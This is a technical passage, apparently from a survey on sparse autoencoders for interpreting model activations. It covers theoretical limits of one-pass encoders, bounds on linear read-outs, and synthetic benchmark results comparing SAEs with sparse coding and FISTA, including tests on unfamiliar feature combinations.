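Let s be the true code, so that y = Ds, and let the encoder be ReLU(Wy). The raw scores Wy equal Ps, where P = WD is an N-by-N matrix. Pᵢⱼ is the response of the encoder's row for feature i to the atom of feature j. The argument for non-negative strengths has four steps.

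1. If feature j is active alone at strength 1, the encoder must return 1 for j and 0 for everything else. So Pⱼⱼ = 1, and Pᵢⱼ ≤ 0 for every other i.
2. If features i and j are both active at strength 1, the score for i is 1 + Pᵢⱼ. It must equal 1, so Pᵢⱼ = 0.
3. Any two features can be active together, so every off-diagonal entry is zero and P is the identity matrix, which has rank N.
4. But P is the product of W and D, and everything it computes passes through M dimensions. Its rank is at most M, which is less than N.

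A ReLU sets a negative response to zero, which is the right output only if the feature is absent. Step 2 uses this fact. O'Neill and colleagues also allow negative strengths and require recovery only up to sign, but the contradiction is the same.

The theorem is about recovering exact strengths for every code with at most K active features, where K is at least 2. It does not give the size of the gap or the encoder's error rate, and it does not apply to encoders with several steps, such as LISTA.

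O'Neill and colleagues state without proof that the theorem extends to encoders with biases, and they do not treat TopK. The arguments about biases and TopK from here to the discussion of typical inputs are my own.

The restriction to K ≥ 2 is essential. Any number of atoms can be arranged in three dimensions like the ribs of an umbrella, all at the same angle to the handle. The plane through the origin and an atom's two neighbours then has only that atom on one side. A ReLU row perpendicular to this plane and pointing to that side fires only for that atom, and scaling the row gives the exact strength. Three dimensions are therefore enough for a million features if no two are ever active together. More generally, step 2 forces Pᵢⱼ to zero only for pairs that do occur together, so features that never do can share dimensions and still be recovered exactly.

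Biases do not help recover exact strengths. If feature i is active alone, its output Pᵢᵢsᵢ + bᵢ must equal sᵢ for every possible strength. If at least two strengths are possible, this requires Pᵢᵢ = 1 and bᵢ = 0, so the original proof still applies.

TopK and JumpReLU fail for the same reason. When either rule keeps two features, each output is still a linear function of the two strengths. The outputs are exact for all strengths only if neither feature's row responds to the other's atom, which again makes P the identity. TopK with K = 1 succeeded on the three atoms because it never keeps two features.

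Finding the correct support, meaning the right set of active features, is a weaker requirement than recovering their exact strengths. It is also more important, because a least-squares refit of the selected atoms can then restore the strengths exactly. ReLU and JumpReLU still fail if strengths can take any positive value. If the row for i responded positively to atom j, a strong j would switch on an absent i, and if it responded negatively, a strong j would switch off a weak i. Pᵢⱼ must therefore be zero again.

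TopK does slightly better because a disturbance that raises or lowers all scores equally does not change their order. For TopK to find the correct support at all strengths, each atom must have the same effect on every row except its own. P is then a diagonal matrix plus a matrix of rank 1, so its rank is at least N − 1, and M must also be at least N − 1. The earlier example of three directions at 120 degrees meets this bound exactly, with N = 3 and M = 2. If features 1 and 2 are active at strengths a and b, the scores are a − b/2, b − a/2 and −(a + b)/2, and the third is always the smallest. TopK with K = 2 therefore finds every pair, though it gets the strengths wrong. Needing one fewer dimension makes no difference when a dictionary has several times more atoms than dimensions.

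One pass can identify the active features in every code if the strengths have a limited range and the atoms overlap little. Suppose every active strength lies between 1 and r, no two atoms overlap by more than c, and the encoder uses the dictionary as its weights. A present feature then scores at least 1 − (K − 1)rc, and an absent one at most Krc. A single threshold separates them for every code if (2K − 1)rc is less than 1. With four active features (K = 4) and strengths between 1 and 2, this works for overlaps of up to 0.07. The encoder can still get the strengths wrong for nearly every code.

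### Recovery for typical inputs

The worst case requires many overlaps to add up in the same direction, which is rare if features combine at random. For random combinations, Rangamani, Mukherjee and colleagues proved in *Sparse coding and autoencoders* (2017) that a single ReLU layer recovers the support with high probability.

The analysis assumes that the encoder's rows lie close to the true atoms, that no two atoms overlap by more than a small amount c, and that strengths are random between a and b with mean m. With an exact dictionary, the interference on an inactive feature is a sum of random terms, one for each of the K active features, and its mean is at most mKc. The encoder subtracts 2mKc as its bias. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that an inactive feature still fires is at most exp(−2Km²/(b − a)²). For strengths spread evenly between 1 and 10 and 20 active features,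 this bound is about 1 in 3 million.

The conditions are strict because active features must also remain active after the subtraction. The proof requires a to be at least (b + 2m)Kc, so for the same strengths the overlap c can be at most 1/(21K), or 0.0024 with 20 active features. Random directions in 768 dimensions typically overlap by 0.036, and a random dictionary would need more than 176,000 dimensions to satisfy the condition. Rangamani and colleagues' simulations had 100 dimensions and up to 4,096 features, but only one or two features were active at a time.

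*Autoencoders Learn Generative Linear Models* (Nguyen, Wong and Hegde, 2018) covers two kinds of code. If strengths are positive or negative at random, the interference terms tend to cancel, and one pass with a threshold at half the smallest strength recovers every sign with high probability for K up to about M/log M. The terms need not cancel when strengths are non-negative, as in most SAEs, so the proof requires overlaps below δ/K and K at most on the order of 1/δ², where δ is the distance between the encoder's rows and the true atoms. Nguyen and colleagues call this limit rather restrictive and suspect it comes from their method of proof.

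They also showed that gradient descent moves the weights to a small neighbourhood of the true dictionary if the weights start fairly near it. Neither work shows that training from an arbitrary start gets that close.

O'Neill and colleagues discuss both results and find no conflict. An encoder can succeed on nearly all random codes and still fail on some, and their theorem requires only one failure. The two results also use different standards of success. Rangamani and Nguyen check only whether a feature is active, so an output of 2.5 for a feature with true strength 2 counts as correct for them but as a failure under the theorem.

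### The cost of reading features linearly

Recovering every code exactly in one pass requires as many dimensions as features. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) asked how many fewer dimensions are enough if small errors are allowed. They consider a linear read-out, Wy, with no threshold or ReLU. Each of its N outputs must be within ε of the corresponding feature's true strength, for every code with at most K active features and strengths between −1 and 1. The designer may choose both the dictionary and the read-out.

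Proofs for a fixed ε show that linear recovery needs the number of dimensions, M, to be at least of the order of (K²/log K) log(N/K), and that the order of K² log N is enough. The number of features, N, can still grow exponentially with M, but the dimensions needed grow roughly with the square of K. Nonlinear recovery needs only the order of K log(N/K) dimensions.

The upper bound comes from keeping all overlaps below ε/K, so that K of them cannot add up to more than ε. Random directions achieve this once M is of the order of K² log N/ε². For the lower bound, Garg and colleagues start, like O'Neill and colleagues, from the fact that WD has rank at most M. By a theorem of Alon, a low-rank matrix with ones on its diagonal must have a large off-diagonal entry. Every sufficiently large group of features therefore contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/K. Turán's theorem then implies that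 some feature has at least 2K such interferers. At least K of these interfere with the same sign, so their total interference exceeds ε when all K are active.

The overlaps that matter in this proof are between one feature's encoder row and another feature's atom. Overlaps between atoms need not make the read-out inaccurate. Garg and colleagues construct a case in which all atoms point in nearly the same direction and each feature's row is nearly perpendicular to its own atom, yet the read-out is still accurate. This requires long vectors. If rows and atoms both have lengths near 1, each row must point in nearly the same direction as its own atom. A difference between a feature's encoder row and its atom is therefore not in itself a sign of error.

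*Stop Probing, Start Coding* illustrates the bounds with a million features, 100 of them active. Nonlinear recovery then needs about 920 dimensions, and linear recovery needs about 20,000. A typical language model's activations have 4,096 dimensions, which is enough for nonlinear recovery but far too few for linear recovery.

These figures use 1 for the unknown constants in both formulas, so they indicate scaling, not actual requirements. The lower bound also doesn't cover this example, because it requires ε to exceed √5 K^1.5/√N, which is 2.2 here. Allowing an error of 2.2 places no constraint on strengths between −1 and 1. The upper bound does have explicit constants, but its construction needs 2.2 million dimensions for ε = 0.5, which is more than one per feature.

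Garg and colleagues were mainly interested in K of order log N, which is about 14 for a million features. At this K, the lower bound applies for any ε above 0.12. With constants of 1, the two formulas give about 160 and 830 dimensions, both well within the width of current models. The loss from a linear read-out therefore depends heavily on how many features are active at once.

An SAE encoder applies a threshold after its linear step, so absent features may score, say, 0.4, as long as present ones score more. A linear read-out without a threshold has to return nearly 0 for every absent feature. This freedom does not change how the required number of dimensions scales. Garg and colleagues show that if features are either on or off, classifying each one correctly with its own threshold still takes on the order of (K²/log K) log(N/K) dimensions. Adding a bias and a ReLU does not change this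 result, since neither can reverse the order of two scores. The proof does not cover TopK, where whether a feature is kept also depends on the other features' scores.

Vompa returns to typical inputs and finds that the square disappears. For any fixed support and a dictionary of random directions, without noise, all N linear readings are within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ if

M ≥ (2K/ε²) ln(2N/δ)

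where δ is now the probability of failure. Interference from K random overlaps grows like √K instead of K, because most of it cancels. With a million features, ε = 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives about 2,100 dimensions for 14 active features and 15,300 for 100. A 4,096-dimensional model could thus support one-pass decoding of typical inputs with around 25 active features.

| Decoder | What it must recover | For which codes | Dimensions needed, up to a constant |
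|---|---|---|---|
| Minimising total strength | exact code | all | K log(N/K) |
| One pass with ReLU | exact strengths | all, K ≥ 2 | N |
| Linear | strengths within ε | all | between (K²/log K) log(N/K) and K² log N |
| Linear plus threshold | on or off | all on-off codes | the same |
| Linear, with or without threshold | strengths within ε | most, with random atoms | K log N |

The last row depends on the atoms being random and unrelated to which features occur together. In real networks the two may well be related. Vompa gives "Christmas" and "December" as an example of features that often occur together and may point in similar directions. The overlap then helps a linear reader with familiar combinations but causes errors with unusual ones, such as Christmas in July.

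These results all concern the best possible encoder, which training may not find. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derived a closed-form solution for trained SAEs in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* and found that it generally fails to recover the true features fully unless they are extremely sparse. They trace part of the problem to the objective, which rewards reconstructing the mixed activations rather than the features, and propose reweighting it.

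### The geometry each activation rule assumes

Thresholds and competition also differ in the shapes of the regions they can pick out. A ReLU or JumpReLU feature switches on for activations in a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) concludes that ReLU and JumpReLU both assume linearly separable concepts, so that a flat boundary can divide each concept from the rest. The third atom of the opening example is not linearly separable, because it lies between the other two.

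A TopK feature fires where its score is among the K largest. That region is a union of wedges with their tips at the origin, so TopK assumes that concepts differ by angle. Its fixed K also fits poorly when some concepts need one dimension and others need many.

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, describe these rules as projections. ReLU returns the non-negative vector closest to the raw scores, and TopK returns the closest one with at most K nonzero entries. So the encoder does solve an optimisation problem, but not the right one. It minimises ‖z − Wy‖², the distance to the scores, where sparse coding minimises ‖y − Dz‖², the distance to the activation. If W is the transposed dictionary, the two differ, apart from a constant, by

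zᵀ(DᵀD − I)z

which is the total overlap among the active features, weighted by their strengths. One pass leaves out exactly this term.

Hindupur and colleagues tested the assumptions on clusters of points in a plane, with each cluster standing for a concept. No single ReLU or JumpReLU feature fired selectively for a cluster surrounded by others, and TopK also struggled. Their alternative, SpaDE, scores an activation by its distance from learned prototypes, and it handled clusters whether or not others surrounded them. But these concepts are regions of space, while the sparse coding model treats a feature as a direction that can be present at any strength. A method that does well on clusters may therefore be no better at separating sums of features.

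Several half-spaces together can isolate a concept that no single half-space can. In the opening example, the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) fire together only when the third atom is active. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) measured this effect on a surrounded concept using the F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases that are found. The best single ReLU feature scored 0.41, and seven together scored 0.89. For TopK, the score rose from 0.44 with one feature to 0.96 with three.

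Combining features also helped when the concept was easy to separate but the dictionary fitted it badly. In that case, three ReLU features raised the F1 score from 0.48 to nearly 1. Needing several features therefore doesn't prove that the encoder is too simple. It still matters to anyone reading the features one at a time, because the code contains the information about the concept but no single entry represents it.

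### Do real dictionaries meet the conditions?

Checking the restricted isometry property directly is impractical because a dictionary of 4,096 atoms has too many subsets to test. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) relaxes it to an approximate version that has to hold only for atoms in the supports of two codes that actually occur. Nelson et al. prove that two SAEs trained on the same distribution then learn nearly the same dictionary and codes, apart from the order and signs of the features, provided that reconstruction error is low and the combinations of features are sufficiently varied.

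Without such a condition, a stable dictionary is not enough to determine which features an encoder selects. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, every continuous encoder has an alternative that reconstructs equally well but selects different features on some inputs.

To measure the condition, they take the 2K atoms with the highest scores for an activation, add up each atom's squared overlaps with the others, and average the sums. The average was 0.183 in a TopK SAE with K = 40, trained on the 768-dimensional activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The expected value for 2K = 80 random directions is 79/768, or 0.103, so the SAE's atoms that respond to the same activation overlap more than random ones, though not drastically. Penalising these overlaps during training reduced the average to 0.114.

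Even random atoms do not satisfy the classical condition at this size. By the standard formula for random matrices, a typical set of 80 directions in 768 dimensions has a δ of about 0.75, well above the guarantee's limit of 0.41. The guarantee could hold for at most about 13 active features. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, so recovery may still work when it fails, and Nelson and colleagues tested how well.

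Each SAE was trained several times with different random seeds. For the same activations, the sets of active features from two runs were compared by dividing the number of features active in both by the number active in either. The encoders were then discarded, and codes were computed from the same dictionaries with orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP), which refits all strengths after choosing each feature. The synthetic data had 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions, with positive and negative strengths.

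| Data and model | Reconstruction error | Agreement of encoder's supports | Agreement of OMP's supports | Similarity of dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, TopK | 0.447 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| Synthetic, TopK with signed strengths | 0.318 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Synthetic, signed, overlap penalty | 0.318 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Synthetic, signed, overlap penalty, five-step encoder | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
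| Pythia, TopK | 0.166 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Pythia, TopK with signed strengths | 0.177 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| Pythia, signed, overlap penalty | 0.179 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| Pythia, signed, overlap penalty, five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.80 |

On synthetic data, the standard TopK model was at a disadvantage because its strengths cannot be negative and half of the true strengths were negative. Once the model allowed both signs, the dictionaries became similar and OMP extracted nearly the same supports from them. The one-pass encoder did not, so the remaining fault was clearly in the encoder. A LISTA-style encoder with five steps removed this fault almost completely, and the dictionary improved as well.

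On Pythia the pattern reversed, and the one-pass encoders agreed with each other more than the OMP codes did. The five-step encoder gave the lowest error but also the lowest agreement. Results were similar for DINOv2, a vision model, except that the overlap penalty also improved the encoder's agreement, from 0.52 to 0.59. Nelson and colleagues conclude that the remaining obstacle for the five-step encoder is optimisation, not expressive power.

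Another explanation is that the assumption of low error fails. The guarantee becomes tight only as the reconstruction error approaches zero, and on real activations of length 1 the error stayed between 0.15 and 0.24. At that level of error, several different codes may fit about equally well, and a more flexible encoder can produce more of them.

Agreement between runs is also an imperfect measure of correctness. If only one decomposition is right, disagreement means at least one run is wrong, but two one-pass encoders can agree because they share the same limitation. Without known features, the Pythia experiment therefore cannot show whether the simple encoder, which had higher agreement, is more accurate than OMP.

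## Tests on synthetic data with familiar combinations of features

With synthetic data, the researcher chooses the features. Usually, the researcher draws a dictionary D, draws a sparse code s for each sample, and computes the activation as y = Ds. Because D and s are both known, the learned dictionary and the learned codes can be scored separately, which is not possible with Pythia's activations. The researcher can also supply either D or s and test how well a method finds the other. In the experiments below, training and test samples come from the same distribution. A harder test would withhold some combinations of features from training.

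### How MCC scores codes and dictionaries

An autoencoder learns its features in an arbitrary order, so any score must first pair them with the true ones. O'Neill and colleagues compute the correlation, across samples, between the strengths of every true feature and every learned one. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total, and the mean correlation coefficient is the average over the pairs:

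MCC = (1/N) Σ |corr(sᵢ, z′ᵢ)|

where z′ᵢ is the learned feature paired with true feature i. The same formula can score a dictionary if the correlation is between direction vectors instead of strengths. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, a large synthetic benchmark, use the cosine similarity between directions and apply MCC only to the dictionary.

MCC obscures several kinds of error. Correlation ignores scale, so it does not detect shrinkage, and an otherwise exact code with every strength halved still scores 1. Tiny nonzero strengths for absent features hardly lower the score. An average of 0.9 may mean that every feature is slightly wrong, or that most are exact and a few are missing.

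A random dictionary can also score well above zero. The best pairing of 16 random directions in eight dimensions with 16 others gives an average correlation of roughly 0.6, so a dictionary MCC of 0.7 is little better than chance in a problem that small. In SynthSAEBench, which has 768 dimensions, a random dictionary scores about 0.15.

Finally, a dictionary MCC does not measure how well the encoder works. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) includes a control that shuffles an SAE's decoder directions among its features. Nearly every feature then adds the wrong direction to the reconstruction, but the dictionary MCC stays the same because it pairs learned directions with true ones regardless of their order.

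### Supplying the codes, the dictionary or neither

O'Neill and colleagues' main experiments use 16 features in 8 dimensions. Each sample has exactly three active features, with strengths drawn from a standard normal distribution. The experiments differ in how much of the ground truth the methods receive.

| Supplied | Methods compared | Result for codes | Result for dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
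| True codes, as training targets | one-pass and multilayer encoders | widest multilayer encoder about 0.1 MCC higher | not learned |
| True dictionary | the same, plus per-sample optimisation started from the one-pass encoder | multilayer nearly 10% above one-pass; per-sample optimisation highest | given |
| Neither | all of these, plus sparse coding | sparse coding over 10% above the rest, which are nearly equal | multilayer and sparse coding about 10% above one-pass |

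The absolute scores are hard to interpret because half of the true strengths are negative, and a ReLU cannot output a negative number. A code that returned every positive strength exactly, and zero for every negative one, would have an MCC of 0.73. The multilayer encoders have the same limitation, and the sparse coding runs apparently do too, since an appendix describes their codes as exponentials, which are always positive. The differences between methods are therefore more informative than how far each score is from 1.

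When the true codes serve as targets, there is no decoder, and the encoder learns to maximise the cosine similarity between its output and the true code. A bad dictionary or a misleading objective therefore cannot explain why the one-pass encoder does worse here. The remaining explanations are its limited capacity and its training. Capacity is the more likely cause, given the theorem that one pass cannot recover every code. The multilayer encoder does better, but with 1,024 hidden units it needs 192 times as many multiplications per code as the one-pass encoder.

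The experiment with the true dictionary is the most direct test of whether one trained encoder can serve a fixed set of features. O'Neill and colleagues froze the decoder at the true dictionary and trained only the encoders, to minimise reconstruction error. The one-pass encoder produced worse codes than multilayer encoders with 32 and 256 hidden units, which converged to about the same score. A hidden layer of 32 units was therefore enough for the whole gain, though it takes six times as much computation per code as one pass.

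Per-sample optimisation's lead in this experiment is harder to interpret. According to the formulas in the paper, the encoders minimised only reconstruction error, while per-sample optimisation also had an L1 penalty. Only a sparsity term favours the true code over others that reconstruct the same activation. Per-sample optimisation may therefore have done best because it searched better or because it had a better objective, so its lead does not measure the amortisation gap. The comparison between the two kinds of encoder does not have this problem, because they shared an objective.

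Per-sample optimisation lost its advantage when the methods had to learn both the dictionary and the codes. With the SAE's own dictionary, it produced codes about as good as the encoder's, most likely because that dictionary was too inaccurate for better inference to help.

The SAE's encoder may have caused the faults in its dictionary. The multilayer autoencoder had the same kind of linear decoder and the same training objective, and its dictionary was about 10% better, though its codes were, oddly, only slightly better. Sparse coding, which uses per-sample inference during and after dictionary learning, did well on both dictionary and codes. In this small problem, per-sample inference helped most when the dictionary was given or had been learned with such inference.

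O'Neill and colleagues ran this last comparison five times, with 1,024 training samples and 1,024 test samples. There are 560 ways to choose 3 features from 16, and a random training set of that size misses about one in six of them. The test set therefore included some combinations that were not in the training set, but only by chance, and every pair of features was well represented in training.

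### Larger problems, rare features and compute

O'Neill and colleagues then varied the number of features N and the number of dimensions M, with 3 or 9 features active, and again gave the methods neither the codes nor the dictionary. Sparse coding inferred codes more accurately than the SAE in essentially every setting, and its lead was larger where compressed sensing predicts that the codes are recoverable. This is expected if the SAE's inference is at fault, because a better solver helps little where the activation does not determine the code. The multilayer encoder performed about as well as the SAE throughout, with a slight advantage as M grew.

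A larger run repeated only the experiment with the true codes as targets, using 1,000 features in 200 dimensions, with 20 active and 500,000 training samples. The multilayer encoders' lead was slightly larger than in the small problem. There are about 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 features from 1,000, so practically every test sample was a new combination, and the encoders cannot have succeeded by memorising them.

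In this run, encoders with 256, 512 and 1,024 hidden units all overtook the one-pass encoder after about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations, which a current data-centre processor can perform in a few seconds. In the small problem, the number of operations needed was also the same for all widths. O'Neill and colleagues take this as evidence that the one-pass encoder's architecture, and not simply its size, limits its performance.

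The threshold is for total compute, most of which is used in training. For a dictionary that will encode billions of activations, the extra compute per code matters more, and it is proportionally much smaller in the larger problem. There, an encoder with 1,024 hidden units needs about six times as many multiplications as one pass, and an encoder with 256 units needs only about 1.5 times as many. O'Neill and colleagues describe the extra computation as slight in their lay summary. That is fair for the narrower encoders in the larger problem, but not for the widest encoder in the small one.

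Real features differ greatly in how often they occur. To imitate this, O'Neill and colleagues repeated the small experiments with a Zipf distribution, in which the second feature has half the weight of the first, the third has a third of it, and so on. The weights affected both how often a feature was active and how strongly. With the true codes as targets, multilayer encoders' scores rose from about 0.6 to 0.8, and with the true dictionary the best scores rose from about 0.75 to 0.85. When the methods were given neither the codes nor the dictionary, scores fell from 0.7–0.8 to 0.5–0.6, and sparse coding's lead shrank.

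Uneven frequencies made inference with known features easier, because a few common, strong features account for most of the activity. They also made dictionary learning harder, because the rare features are weak and appear in few examples. Better inference cannot make up for a shortage of examples, which may be why sparse coding lost some of its lead.

These comparisons used weak versions of both methods. The SAEs used a plain ReLU rather than TopK or JumpReLU, and biases made no significant difference. The sparse coding runs used simple gradient descent, which left every strength slightly above zero. In a separate test, O'Neill and colleagues used least angle regression (LARS), an algorithm that solves the L1 problem exactly. It scored considerably higher on both codes and dictionary than any gradient-based method, so the main experiments understate what sparse coding can do. They may also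 understate what SAEs can do, and O'Neill and colleagues left a comparison of the best versions to future work. All their data had independent features and a constant number of active ones.

### Newer encoders and correlated features

Later benchmarks use stronger SAEs and more realistic data, but they train the dictionary and the inference method together. None of the benchmarks below repeats the comparison of inference methods on the true dictionary.

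Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and only positive strengths. They gave each SAE the correct number of features and the correct target for how many should be active. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE found 99.9% of the true directions. Three other types found almost none:

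- BatchTopK keeps the highest scores in a whole batch of activations, so the number of active features can vary from one activation to the next. It found 3 of the 3,200 directions to within a cosine similarity of 0.8.
- JumpReLU did about as badly.
- Matryoshka SAEs, which also did badly, train nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own, so that general features come first.

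These three SAEs still explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. Good reconstruction was therefore no sign of a correct dictionary.

All four types compute their scores with the same kind of linear map, so a one-pass encoder does not in itself prevent learning a nearly perfect dictionary, at least when features are independent and equally common. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK succeeds because its fixed limit leaves fewer alternative solutions for training to find. The limit works even though the true number of active features varies around 20 and matches the limit in only about one sample in eleven. The experiment did not score the codes, so the TopK encoder may still have assigned the features badly.

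When feature frequencies had a heavy tail, TopK's recovery fell to 43% of the features, and the others recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. This agrees with the Zipf experiments, where dictionary learning was also the part that got worse.

SynthSAEBench adds structure among the features. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active, and most features belong to a hierarchy. A child feature, such as a breed of dog, can be active only if its parent is, and only one child of a parent can be active at a time. Feature frequencies follow a heavy-tailed distribution, and besides the dependencies from the hierarchy, all the features have weak random correlations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE on 200 million samples each. They gave each SAE only 4,096 features, reasoning that a language model probably contains more features than any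 SAE trained on it.

They scored each learned feature as a detector of the true feature closest to it in direction. Matryoshka SAEs, which had failed in the previous experiment, did best, with an F1 score of about 0.88. One likely reason for the better result is lower interference. If active features have equal strength and random directions, the interference on an absent feature's reading is typically √(K/M) times that strength. This factor is 0.21 here and 0.45 in the data of Korznikov and colleagues. The SAEs also had room only for the more common features.

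Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then used the true labels to train a logistic regression probe for each of the 4,096 most common features. The probes reached an average F1 of 0.974. Each probe is one row of weights with a threshold, which is also what a JumpReLU encoder uses to decide whether a feature is active. One pass of such an encoder can therefore detect these features much better than any of the SAEs did. Vafaii and colleagues prove that when a feature's direction overlaps with others, a single linear projection of the activation cannot generally give the exact probability that the feature is present. On this data, however, yes-or-no decisions based on such a projection can still be close to correct.

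Most of the shortfall on this benchmark must therefore come from what the SAEs learned, not from what their encoders can express. One possible cause is the training objective, since an SAE with fewer features than the data can reduce its reconstruction error by mixing several true features into one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard this mixing as a central failure of current SAEs. However, the probes have an easier task, because they are trained on labels and only have to detect whether a feature is active, not how strongly.

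The benchmark also lets researchers vary one property at a time. Stronger correlations between features raised the explained variance of most SAEs and slightly lowered F1, with mixed effects on MCC. Increasing superposition had much larger effects, so assuming independent features was probably not the most serious simplification in the earlier experiments. A wider range of strengths lowered F1 for every type of SAE, because weak activations became hard to tell from interference. The theory of one-pass thresholds predicts the same problem.

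The matching pursuit SAE, the only one in this comparison that selects features in several steps, had the best reconstruction but poor MCC and F1. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions, its explained variance rose while its MCC and F1 fell. They conclude that it uses chance overlaps between features to reconstruct activations without learning the features themselves, and suggest that more expressive encoders can easily overfit in this way. This is good evidence against training with matching pursuit, but weaker evidence against iterative inference in general, because matching pursuit cannot undo a wrong choice.

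BeFOND, the iterative method of Vafaii and colleagues, gave the opposite result on nearly the same data. With 4,096 learned features, it had the highest MCC at every number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. Its lead over the one-pass SAEs grew as the features overlapped more. With 16,384 learned features, one for each true feature, it also had the highest F1, overall and for the rarest quarter of features.

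BeFOND differs from an SAE in its objective, learning rule and inference, so this comparison cannot show which of them helped. A more specific test, an ablation, removed the terms through which active features suppress overlapping ones. This made the learned dictionary worse, and the effect increased with overlap. The result is direct evidence that inference without such corrections can damage the dictionary, though the ablation used only one random seed. Iterative inference alone was not enough to match BeFOND, since another iterative method, which used a standard optimiser to learn its dictionary, also scored lower.

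The benchmark may also favour BeFOND. BeFOND models each feature as either on or off, and in SynthSAEBench a feature's strength typically varies by little more than a tenth of its mean. Vafaii and colleagues also switched off the option that makes a child feature's strength depend on its parent's. Features with widely varying strengths would be a harder test. BeFOND is also slow. It used 200 inference steps per sample in these tests, and the current implementation takes 12 to 14 times as long to train as a BatchTopK SAE.

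## Tests on synthetic data with new combinations of features

In a compositional shift, inputs contain familiar features in combinations that were absent from the encoder's training data. Once the dictionary is fixed, FISTA and other per-sample solvers treat a new combination like any other, because they have not learned which features usually occur together. A trained encoder may have learned this and come to rely on it. Tests on familiar combinations cannot detect this reliance, because the encoder does well on them.

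### How an encoder can be right in training and wrong afterwards

The earlier example had three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, with non-negative strengths. Suppose the training data contain features 1 and 2 together, and features 2 and 3 together, but never features 1 and 3. The three directions sum to zero, so a row of weights that gives 1 along the first direction and 0 along the second must give −1 along the third. After a ReLU, this row gives the exact strength of feature 1 on all the training data. When features 1 and 2 are active, it returns z₁. When features 2 and 3 are active, its output before the ReLU is −z₃, which the ReLU sets to zero.

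On the withheld pair, the same row gives z₁ − z₃. If feature 1 has strength 0.9 and feature 3 has strength 0.6, the encoder outputs 0.3 for feature 1, and the mirror-image row for feature 3 outputs zero. If the two features have the same strength, both are zero in the code.

Feature 2 needs a hidden layer, which can compute two linear readings and keep the larger. The encoder then makes no errors in training. If a hidden layer did the same for features 1 and 3, the encoder would be right on all three pairs. The simpler encoder and this one both fit the training data perfectly, so training does not favour the correct one, which is also more complicated. The dictionary is correct in both cases, so the errors on the withheld pair come from the encoder alone. FISTA with this dictionary codes the withheld pair as accurately as the other two, because the three pairs differ only by a rotation.

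*Stop Probing, Start Coding* uses this split for its smallest experiment. A standard SAE failed to recover the withheld pair, while sparse coding recovered all three features up to scale. The paper also derives the accuracy of a linear classifier that decides whether feature 1 is stronger than 0.5. If the first atom is twice as long as the others and the directions are 120 degrees apart, a classifier that makes no mistakes on the training pairs is right on only 75% of the withheld ones. All its errors are false negatives, because feature 3 pulls the reading for feature 1 below the threshold.

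### Withholding half of one feature's partners

The paper's larger experiments use a random dictionary of 50 to 10,000 features, usually with 10 active at a time, and active features have strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1. In training, feature 1 appears only with features from the first half of the list. When it is absent, the active features come from the whole list. In the shifted test set, feature 1 is always active and all its partners come from the second half. The only pairs that cannot occur in training are therefore those that combine feature 1 with a feature from the second half.

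This shift is narrow, so it is best measured on feature 1 itself. The team trained a logistic classifier on each method's codes to predict whether feature 1 is stronger than 0.5, then tested it on the new combinations, where guessing would be right half the time. MCC on the shifted test set is a less direct measure because it covers many features whose pairings are mostly familiar. It also can't measure the other features in the first half of the list, because they never occur in that test set.

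The comparison includes these methods:

- FISTA with the true dictionary, called the oracle, shows what per-sample inference can achieve when the dictionary is not a problem.
- DL-FISTA has to learn its dictionary, which it refits by least squares after each round of FISTA, according to the project's *Methods* page.
- Four SAEs use ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and matching pursuit.
- A linear probe maps each activation to the feature strengths by ridge regression. It learns from the true strengths, which the SAEs and DL-FISTA never see.

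The team first varied the number of dimensions, with N = 50, 100 or 200 features and K = 3, 5 or 10 active, and scored the codes on familiar combinations. The oracle's MCC rose abruptly to nearly 1 once the number of dimensions passed about 2K ln(N/K), as compressed sensing predicts. For 100 features with 10 active, this is about 46 dimensions. DL-FISTA showed the same jump but needed somewhat more dimensions. The SAEs also improved with more dimensions, but levelled off at an MCC between 0.2 and 0.5. Above the threshold, the activation determines the code, as the oracle's score shows, so a lack of information does not explain the SAEs' low scores. Compositional shift does not explain them either, because the combinations were familiar.

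The next experiment increased the number of features to 10,000, with 10 active and 5,000 training samples.

| Method | MCC of codes, familiar combinations | Accuracy on feature 1, new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| FISTA, true dictionary | at least 0.95 at every size | about 0.97 |
| DL-FISTA | falls to about 0.3 at 10,000 features | 0.92 up to 500 features, below the linear probe at larger sizes |
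| SAEs | 0.2–0.5 | no consistent advantage over a probe on the raw activations |
| Linear probe | below 0.1 at 10,000 features | 0.83 where DL-FISTA reaches 0.92 |

The linear probe shows why accuracy on one label is a poor measure of the whole code. At 10,000 features its MCC was 0.07, but its reading for feature 1 still separated strong from weak activations well, with an AUC of about 0.93. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one.)

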